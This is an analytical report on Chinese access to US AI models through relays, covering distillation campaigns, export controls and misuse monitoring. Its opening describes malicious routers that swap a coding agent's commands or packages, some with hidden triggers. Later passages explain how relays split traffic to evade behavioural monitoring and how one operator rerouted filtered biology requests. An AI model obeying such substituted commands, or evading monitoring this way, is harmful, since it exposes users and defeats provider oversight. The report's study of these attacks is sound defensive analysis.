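The researchers connected a coding agent to each router on an isolated computer and ran every command the router returned. They counted a router as malicious only if it replaced a command or software package with an attacker-controlled one. One paid router and eight free ones did this. For example, a router might replace a command to install a well-known package with one to install a malicious package with nearly the same name. A fingerprint test wouldn't catch such a router, because nearly all its answers could come from the model it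 advertises.

Two of the free routers attacked only under certain conditions. One waited until a customer had sent 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking their user, and only on projects in two programming languages. A buyer who tested either router with a few questions would have found nothing wrong, and other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

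The researchers also planted credentials in their requests. With 17 free routers, someone later used a planted key for Amazon's cloud, and with one, someone stole cryptocurrency worth less than $50. Neither happened with any of the 28 paid routers, but that is too few to show that paid routers are safe.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless questions without running the commands or including secrets. Their tests therefore contained little to steal or to set off a hidden trigger.

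Secrets can also leak from the companies that run models for a lawful router, as Dragos's test showed. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Dragos's researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone used one, Dragos knew which prompt it came from.

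Dragos found attackers inside three companies that host AI models, none of which knew they were there. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during several short periods in late October. They tried some of the keys planted in those requests within hours and eventually used them to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon. Constantin reports that resellers and a Chinese AI laboratory also used some of the planted secrets, and some leaks involved no break-in.

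On 22 November, OpenRouter said it had dropped three hosting providers. It also withdrew the "Zero Data Retention" label, a promise not to keep customers' data, from 125 of the models that outside companies hosted for it, some only as a precaution. The company said the research showed no breach of its own systems. Dragos's results show that a customer can lose data even through a router that has permission and publishes its rules. They can't show how often Chinese relays steal data, because Dragos wasn't testing those relays.

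### Why relay sales overstate access

Some relayed requests do reach US models. When Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups, outsiders used it to generate 100 million tokens from GPT-5.4. The researchers owned the account, so they didn't have to rely on a relay's claim about which model answered. They couldn't always tell whether the requests came from a relay's customers or from someone else.

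A provider's records also cover only requests that reached its models, so the requests in Anthropic's counts of fraudulent accounts went to Claude, whatever a relay told its customers. But those counts include only the accounts Anthropic caught, and they can't reliably show which users were in China.

Relay sales figures, by contrast, may show who paid but not which model answered, and adding them up counts the same tokens again each time they are resold. Suppose a Taobao shop sells a million tokens labelled as Claude Opus and buys them from a relay, which gets 60% of those tokens from Opus and the rest from a cheaper model. Adding up both businesses' sales gives two million tokens of Opus, but Anthropic has supplied only 600,000. If the relay also bills for twice as many tokens as were used, Anthropic has supplied only 300,000.

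No audit provides a market-wide percentage that could correct for this. The share of relays that fail a test can differ from the share of requests diverted, because a relay that fails may still send most of its requests to the real model, and one that passes may divert a quarter of them. The samples also don't weight relays by number of customers. If one large relay supplies the real model and nine tiny ones don't, 90% of relays fail, but nearly all customers get the model they paid for.

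## How far do Chinese AI labs use relays to train on US model outputs?

Anthropic and three US agencies say that Chinese labs have used relays to collect training data from American models, but none has said how much of the data came that way. The data probably helps the labs, but the public evidence doesn't establish the agencies' claim that it is the core of how the labs develop models.

### From a question to a trained model

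The term "distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI traces the term to a 2015 paper in which one model learns to match the probabilities another assigns to its possible outputs. Providers' APIs don't reveal enough for this, so a laboratory that distils through an API trains on the text the stronger model writes.

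A lab that wants its model to get better at repairing software needs tasks, such as ten thousand broken programs, each with a test that shows whether a repair works. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting such prompts is now often the hardest part. A lab can also have the stronger model invent them, and Anthropic says distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks.

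The laboratory then sends the tasks to the stronger model and saves the answers. It also wants the written reasoning, because a finished repair shows what to change but not how to find the fault. Many US developers hide this reasoning from customers, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that some prompts still get models to reveal it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek instead referred Claude to a completed answer and asked it to write out the reasoning behind it step by step. This text is a reconstruction and may differ from how Claude reached the answer.

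A lab can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. A simple program can check whether a single repair passes its test, but larger tasks are harder to grade. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language, where a grader has to judge whether every connected feature still works. The lab can send its model's attempts to Claude with a list of criteria and use the scores as rewards in training.

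Before training, the lab removes collected answers that fail their tests, repeat one another or contain errors, and it may use the stronger model to do this. Lambert considers most distillation routine data processing of this kind, which uses many tokens to get a few good ones.

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which makes the laboratory's model more likely to write the saved answers. The model can also pick up incidental habits, which is how Lambert explains why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts new tasks and the laboratory rewards the attempts that succeed. Claude's saved answers are of little use at this stage because the model learns from its own attempts, as Beren (2026) explains in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*.

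### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The DeepSeek accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing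 of the requests with the company's public product plans. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

These clues are of different kinds, which makes a mistaken attribution less likely, but outsiders can't check the records because Anthropic has not published them. The records can show who sent a request and what it asked for, but not what the sender did with the answer.

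Anthropic infers that the labs were training on Claude's answers because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability. That inference is reasonable for the repetitive traffic but weaker for the total traffic, because the NSA, CISA and FBI later wrote that MiniMax also used Claude Code for internal software development. A MiniMax engineer who asks Claude to fix the company's billing system may leave the same metadata as a colleague collecting training data, and Anthropic doesn't say how it separated the two.

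In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to senators. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, which had seen the letter. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, another Washington think tank, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges across the four companies. It stresses that these are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

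### What OpenAI and the US government added

OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. It wrote that accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had used disguised third-party routers "and other ways that mask their source", and that the employees had built software to query US models automatically and save the answers for distillation. The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the memo and adds that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

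Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI relied on an internal review. OpenAI's statement links DeepSeek staff to routers more directly than Anthropic's does, but the published passages don't include the number of requests the staff sent. OpenAI concluded that the staff's code was for distillation, but the code alone would not prove this, because every API customer writes code to collect a model's outputs.

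Some earlier evidence concerns direct access. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. CNAS reports that Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at a model's reasoning but did not name the actor.

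In the White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards (Asia Times). The memo names no companies (Defense One, 2026). Its account figure is consistent with Anthropic's count of 24,000 from two months earlier, so the White House may have been repeating that count rather than confirming it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing.

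On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave a far more specific account, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also listed the models that individual companies had used. StepFun, for instance, used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agent abilities of its Step 4 model. Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, according to the summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

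The agencies mostly state these findings without showing how they reached them, and at least one of their lists contains a mistake. The list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it could not have used either model to train R1, though it might have used them for later updates of V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without a false account or a relay. These problems don't disprove the other findings, but they are a reason not to treat every claim about which US model was used to train which Chinese one as established.

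### How much of the traffic went through relays?

Nobody has published a breakdown. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 16 million exchanges came through commercial proxy services.

The network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described doesn't supply the missing figure. Anthropic doesn't say which laboratory used the network or whether the network's accounts were among the 24,000, and the network also carried other customers' requests. If all of its accounts were among the 24,000, a single relay would have held over 80% of that total. But the number of accounts is a poor guide to traffic. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, at most about 4% of the total, yet it sent about a fifth of the exchanges.

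Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that part of the traffic was poorly hidden, because IP addresses and payment details would normally lead an investigator only as far as a relay. Metadata is weaker evidence of this, since a relay can pass it on unchanged. Anthropic's count is also biased toward laboratories that hide badly, because they are the easiest to identify. The count is least likely to include a campaign that a careful relay spread among thousands of ordinary customers.

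The three agencies describe at least five pathways: providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators that strip out information about users, transfer stations, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers. Shared subscriptions don't require a relay. The agencies don't quantify the use of any of these pathways.

Relays' own advertising adds little evidence that Chinese labs use them to train on US model outputs. According to CNAS, one large relay claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. Even if that is true, all three employ thousands of programmers who might want help with their code. SCSP makes the more general point that a relay's presence doesn't prove every customer is distilling.

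A laboratory can also get relayed answers without sending requests itself. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime did this by buying records of relay customers' conversations with Claude. Students and programmers would have produced those records in their own work, so Anthropic's count of a laboratory's exchanges would miss them. The published figures are therefore consistent with relays supplying most of the data or only a small part of it.

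### How large the collections were

Exchanges vary in length, but at 2,000 to 10,000 tokens each, 16 million would contain 32 to 160 billion tokens. For comparison, DeepSeek reported fine-tuning R1 on about 800,000 examples. CNAS cites an estimate that this dataset contained 6.4 billion tokens, or about 8,000 per example.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 2,000 to 10,000 per exchange | Size relative to R1's fine-tuning data |
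|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 to 1.5 billion | 5% to 23% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 6.8 to 34 billion | 1 to 5 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 to 130 billion | 4 to 20 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 58 to 288 billion | 9 to 45 times |

Lambert assumes longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, and estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax collecting most of them. The Allen Institute fine-tuned its open model, Olmo 3, on about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. On that basis, the two labs collected enough to make a meaningful difference to a model.

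CNAS overstates what the same estimate implies for all three laboratories that Anthropic named in February. It writes that even if the tokens were divided among them, the volume would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large as that data, which is about one order of magnitude. The laboratories also did not collect equal amounts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens even at Lambert's upper figure, which is less than R1's dataset. Lambert expected these exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

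Token totals also exaggerate how much of the text came from Claude. The ten-request coding session used earlier to explain Team Cymru's ratio, with 290,000 tokens sent and 5,000 received, averages 29,500 tokens per exchange. Without repeated text, the whole session contains only 38,500 tokens, of which Claude wrote 5,000. If all 16 million exchanges looked like this, they would total 472 billion tokens, but only 62 billion without repeats, including 8 billion written by Claude. Those 8 billion tokens are about a sixtieth of the 472 billion, though still more than R1's fine-tuning data.

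The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At the current list price of GPT-6 Astra, 6.4 billion output tokens cost $320,000, and a relay might charge $45,000. Even if DeepSeek threw away nine answers for each one it kept, the list price would total $3.2 million. If distillation saved DeepSeek a great deal of money, most of the saving came from not having to repeat research and training that an American company had already paid for.

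### Kimi K3 and the Chinese replies

In July 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of drawing on Anthropic's Fable while developing its Kimi K3 model, and of building an internal platform for distilling US models on a large scale, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to do the research, distil Fable, and train and release a frontier model in 15 days. He joked that this would be a Guinness World Record.

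Xia's dates leave out the three days in June when Fable was available before the Commerce Department restricted it. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the restriction to 12 June. Counting those days, Moonshot could have used Fable for a total of two or three weeks, spread over the five weeks before K3 came out.

That is still very little time. Lambert, who has no stake in defending Moonshot, concluded that training on Fable 5's answers probably had no effect on K3, because fine-tuning on another model's answers is only the start of a long process. Moonshot might have added a small amount of Fable data near the end. In September, the three agencies nevertheless wrote that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but they gave no amount or date. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that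 researchers had already complained in July that the evidence was missing, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

Xia's answer doesn't cover older models. By February, months before Fable existed, Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. Those exchanges could have contributed to K3 regardless of what happened in July.

Beijing has both denied the US allegations and defended distillation. In July, it rejected the accusation about K3 and insisted that China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September, the Commerce Ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and without legal basis. But it also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington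 of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic agrees, and notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But Anthropic objects to the false accounts and broken terms of service, and the ministry doesn't answer that objection by defending distillation.

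### Experiments on how much the data helps

A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this because they don't have access to the developer's base model, its private training data or the answers it collected, and because each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Researchers have run much smaller tests. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes one in which researchers trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on written solutions from three commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They compared these versions with the original model and with one trained only on questions and final answers.

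| Training data | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini's solutions | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude's solutions | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT's solutions | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on written solutions greatly improved scores on school mathematics, but on competition problems it added only 1 to 5 percentage points over training on plain questions and answers. The model scored near zero before training, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected format, so part of the improvement may have come from learning that format. A lab whose model already solves most such problems would have less to gain. The researchers found that summaries of the reasoning, which are all that some providers show, still helped the student model, but less than full reasoning did.

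Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at larger student models. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several versions of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of training, well below the amount Moonshot or MiniMax allegedly collected.

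R1 is unusually easy to distill from because DeepSeek lets anyone read its full reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't do for Claude. The gains also varied widely between tests. To match distillation, ordinary training would need several times as much computing power on a set of graduate-level science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation is equivalent to multiplying a lab's computing power several times. It doubts that this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

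The strongest American model may not be the best one to copy. Lambert reports that open projects have had great difficulty improving their fine-tuning data by switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. Training on some teachers' answers makes the student model worse. A lab with 100 billion tokens of Claude's text therefore still has to work out which of them to use, which is a research problem.

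### "The core—not merely a supplement"

The three agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. This evidence shows how much the labs wanted the data, but not how much the data improved their models.

CNAS argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake by investing in distillation if it did not help them. It adds that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is less developed than America's, so Chinese laboratories may depend on American models for such data. Some Chinese researchers agree, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who has urged the country's AI companies to break free from "their reliance on shortcuts".

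The low price of the data weakens the point about investment. At relay prices, a large collection costs a lab little compared with a training run, so it could be worth having even if it improved the model only slightly. The shortage of Chinese data suppliers is also ambiguous evidence, because labs may have seen no reason to pay experts while Claude's answers were so cheap.

Others who think distillation matters make more modest claims than the agencies. Anthropic attributes the laboratories' rapid advances to it "in significant part". Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason" for Chinese progress. Just Security also accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign helped.

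The timing of China's progress doesn't settle the matter either. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. It puts the gap at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before or around late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns were under way, and the gap widened during the following year. This doesn't support the idea that the campaigns let China catch up, though distillation may have begun earlier than the agencies could establish, and the gap might have widened more without it.

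Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, thinks the effect of distillation has been overstated. Beren says distilled data mostly gives a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning, where the big gains in ability occur. A lab can do without distilled data. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of another model's reasoning, and it worked, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. This is good evidence that a lab can develop reasoning without copying it. It is weaker evidence that a lab can be completely independent of American models, because the web text that every lab trains on now contains a lot of their output.

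Lambert also doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, and expects its importance to keep falling as reinforcement learning contributes more to a model's final performance. It remains most useful when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead and good initial answers are hard to get elsewhere. Both Lambert and Beren work for organisations that train on other models' outputs, so they have first-hand knowledge of the practice and a reason to defend it.

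According to the White House memo, distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, and gives the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as an example. Lambert recalls a similar case inside Anthropic, when a version of Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Opus, and thinks this was largely due to distillation from Opus. When a distilled model outperforms the original, the lab has added something through its own training, even if copied answers helped at the start.

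Predictions about what would happen if access ended follow from these estimates. Beren expects little harm, because China has plenty of experts who could write the data instead, at a higher price. The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most and large companies such as ByteDance least, since the large companies have valuable data of their own. If Epoch AI's guess is right, the loss would be more serious than either expects, because a lab already short of chips would need several times as much computing power to reach the same result.

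## Does relayed access weaken US export controls?

Relayed access probably weakens US export controls, though nobody has measured by how much. It doesn't usually breach the controls, because BIS has not generally treated a hosted model's answers as exports. But it can still work against their purpose, mainly by helping Chinese laboratories build rival models. Use by ordinary programmers matters much less. Relays have also carried requests from state-linked and military users, but few cases have been documented.

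### The case for denying access

The United States restricts chip sales to China to hold back Chinese AI, especially its military and surveillance uses. Just Security quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calling China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

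Supporters of denying access argue that US models partly make up for the chips Chinese developers lack. The provider's chips generate each answer, so a customer in Shanghai is using hardware that a Chinese company may be unable to buy. A laboratory that trains on the answers also gets some of the benefit of research it didn't pay for. Just Security concludes that distillation undercuts the chip controls "at the software layer".

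Tan describes the same argument about rented chips, in which supporters of controls think it is inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but let the same customer use it remotely. The parallel is imperfect because a company that rents chips can keep the model it trains on them, while a relay's customer keeps only the answers if the provider cuts off access.

The value of relayed answers also depends on how well the chip controls work, because a laboratory that can get good chips needs Claude's answers less. Just Security reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The next month, a US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on newer, smuggled chips. But the November rule on rented chips probably makes Claude's answers more valuable to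 laboratories that lose access to foreign data centres.

### Coding and office work

A programmer who uses Claude to repair a payroll system makes a Chinese company slightly more productive. That does little to narrow the gap in advanced AI that the chip controls are meant to preserve.

Chinese programmers also have good alternatives. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that either an open-weight or a closed model can handle tasks that take less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its price comparison helps explain why people buy from relays anyway. It lists an open-weight model that scores two points below Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Relays usually charge 14% of the official price, which would make Fable less than half the price of that open-weight model. Losing relay access would therefore raise many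 customers' costs more than it would limit what they can do.

A programmer's ordinary work through a relay matters more to export controls when the relay sells its logs, since an AI laboratory can train on them. It also matters more when the programmer works for an AI laboratory.

### Training rival models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that Chinese laboratories "generally" reach Claude through transfer stations, but gives no percentage. It also describes much larger campaigns than Anthropic reported in February, when the total was 16 million exchanges. The new counts for five laboratories, each covering a different period between March and July, add up to about 190 million exchanges, of which Alibaba accounts for more than 151 million.

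Estimates differ on how much this data improves a model. If Epoch AI's tentative guess is right, the data could offset a good part of the disadvantage that the chip controls create, but Lambert and Beren expect a smaller effect.

Laboratories also use Claude for engineering and research work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to develop training infrastructure and to advance research on model design, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. This help would be useful even if distillation had little value. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much time it saved.

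In a third use of relayed access, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Anthropic over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. Anthropic describes this mainly as a way to collect training data, but it also meant that the requests ran on Anthropic's chips instead of Moonshot's. At about 30,000 requests a day, this probably saved Moonshot a modest amount of computation, though a laboratory short of chips could do the same on a larger scale.

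### Military, intelligence and cyber use

The volume of military use is a poor guide to its importance. A weapons engineer may need only a few hundred answers, which would be hard to notice in a busy relay's traffic.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that a hacking group linked to China, which Google calls UNC5673, was using two publicly available relay programs. The group has targeted governments, mostly in South and Southeast Asia. One of the programs let it pool accounts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* credits the finding to Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins. The finding is good evidence that the group wanted pooled access, but Google doesn't say what the group asked the models to do. UNC5673 appears to have run the software for its own use, and Google doesn't report that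 it bought anything from a commercial relay.

Anthropic's biology cases involve commercial relays. In one, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, in work planned for a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their location behind US servers. In another case, a relay had more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft an application for a state-associated laboratory, which took about an hour. The application concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the filter allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

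Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, so neither case necessarily involves China. It also doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A request from the Chinese military probably reached Claude through Moonshot. A user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uploaded records of one person's movements from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The user thought Kimi was answering, so the case is weak evidence that the military needed an American model. Kimi would presumably have answered if Moonshot had not forwarded the request.

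Other users chose Claude deliberately. One used it to write software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked this user to Chinese research institutions including the PLA Academy of Military Sciences. Another used Claude to draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. The two cases show that people in China's defence sector want Claude and have got it, but Anthropic doesn't say that either user went through a relay.

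Military use could also be indirect. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security. If a laboratory improves such a model with Claude's answers, the military can benefit without using a relay itself. None of these sources traces a particular ability in a military system back to a relayed answer.

Chinese groups have used both American and Chinese models in cyber operations. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes a campaign that ran Claude Code with a DeepSeek model for planning. This suggests that spies can run such campaigns without an American model, though these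 spies could not have been sure that DeepSeek's model was answering. Anthropic found that in July, DeepSeek forwarded selected requests from Claude Code users to Claude Opus without telling the users. Neither source reports that this happened to the spies.

### What relays do to misuse monitoring

Qian also makes a safety argument that would apply even if the United States had no rivalry with China. A provider that can't identify its users has trouble stopping any of them, whether they are Chinese programmers, fraudsters or terrorists, though how much trouble depends on the safeguard.

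Checks on individual requests still work, because the provider sees the text. Anthropic's filter blocked the chikungunya application despite the platform's disguise. In another case, a researcher working on bird flu could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models.

Relays do more to weaken checks on a user's behaviour over time. Suppose someone sends 300 requests about a guidance system, each of which could plausibly concern a hobby drone. The requests might alert the provider if they all came from one account. If a relay spreads them evenly over a hundred accounts, each account has only three, mixed with other people's homework and web design. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that pooling software can mask individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring in this way. The effect is smaller when a relay keeps each session on one account to save money, because the provider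 can then read the whole session, but the provider still can't connect it with the same person's work the next day.

Relayed access weakens account bans most. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform in May and worked with partners to take down its relay networks. The operator returned within days, and a few weeks later it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

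The operator also changed the software so that biology questions Claude would reject went to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Anthropic's filter still kept Claude from answering, but the scientists could get an answer from another model without seeing a refusal. One provider's restrictions therefore protect the public only as well as those on the most permissive model the relay offers.

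The loss of traceability extends well beyond Chinese laboratories. A Chinese app studio used relays to chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks through more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using stolen API keys, rotating them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The activist used the same technique as relays but ran the rotation privately instead of buying access from one.

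Providers can still learn about relayed users from their prompts. Anthropic could describe the biology cases in detail because the scientists wrote about their institutions and plans. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the misuse in its September report involved Fable or Mythos, the models with its strictest safeguards.

The safety argument and the argument about chips also support somewhat different policies. The safety argument is a reason to stop anonymous access, but not necessarily to refuse Chinese customers. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, with a contract in its own name, is far easier to trace than an unknown person behind a relay. Someone worried only about misuse might therefore want to sell openly to more Chinese companies, while someone worried about China catching up would want to sell to fewer.

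### Crime, revenue and lost leverage

Qian argues that blocking access feeds a criminal market, because the businesses that get around each new barrier also serve people who commit loan fraud and send phishing messages.

Ending the regional restrictions would remove only part of the harm. Relays would still be far cheaper than the providers, so students and hobbyists would have good reason to keep using them. SOCRadar notes that demand for cheap access is global. Anthropic describes a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers who sold what they claimed was access to Claude but secretly supplied another model, and who stole their customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other relays. Opening the Chinese market would mainly win over companies that want a contract and a reliable service.

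Another objection is that paying Chinese customers bring in revenue and come to depend on American products. Nvidia makes this case for chips, according to Tan, and OpenAI and Google act on similar reasoning when they sell to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore. Relays provide little of either benefit. A relay that runs on shared subscriptions or stolen cards pays the provider little or nothing. Dependence on a model is weaker than dependence on a chip, because a router's customer can easily switch to another model. Supporters of cloud controls reply to Nvidia that access gives Chinese competitors time to catch up and then take customers from American companies.

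Access can also be a source of intelligence. Tan points out that American agencies may be able to learn about Chinese AI work from cloud providers, and would lose that source if the customers left. Anthropic, for example, reports that it learned about weapons proposals, surveillance targets and the inner workings of competitors' training systems, but its model was helping with the work at the time. Tan considers it an open question whether such knowledge justifies allowing the access.

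Cut-offs may also speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Tan makes this point about rented chips, and adds that Washington can use such a threat only once. An early example with models came in 2024, when OpenAI withdrew from China and Zhipu began courting its customers within hours. But Chinese laboratories already compete fiercely, and Tan notes that Beijing is already pushing its technology companies towards domestic chips, so a further cut-off might not speed them up much.

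Relays complicate this objection because they currently take business from Chinese model developers. Closing them would send many customers to Kimi, GLM or Qwen, giving the Chinese laboratories money and usage data they could use to improve their models. Nobody has estimated the size of this effect, but it is a drawback of successful enforcement that supporters of denying access rarely consider.

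### How far behind are Chinese models?

Denying access achieves less if a Chinese model can do nearly the same things a few months later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay by taking an open-weight model's score on a broad index and finding when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

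The figure depends on when the gap is measured. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it then grew by one day each day because no better open-weight model came out. Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

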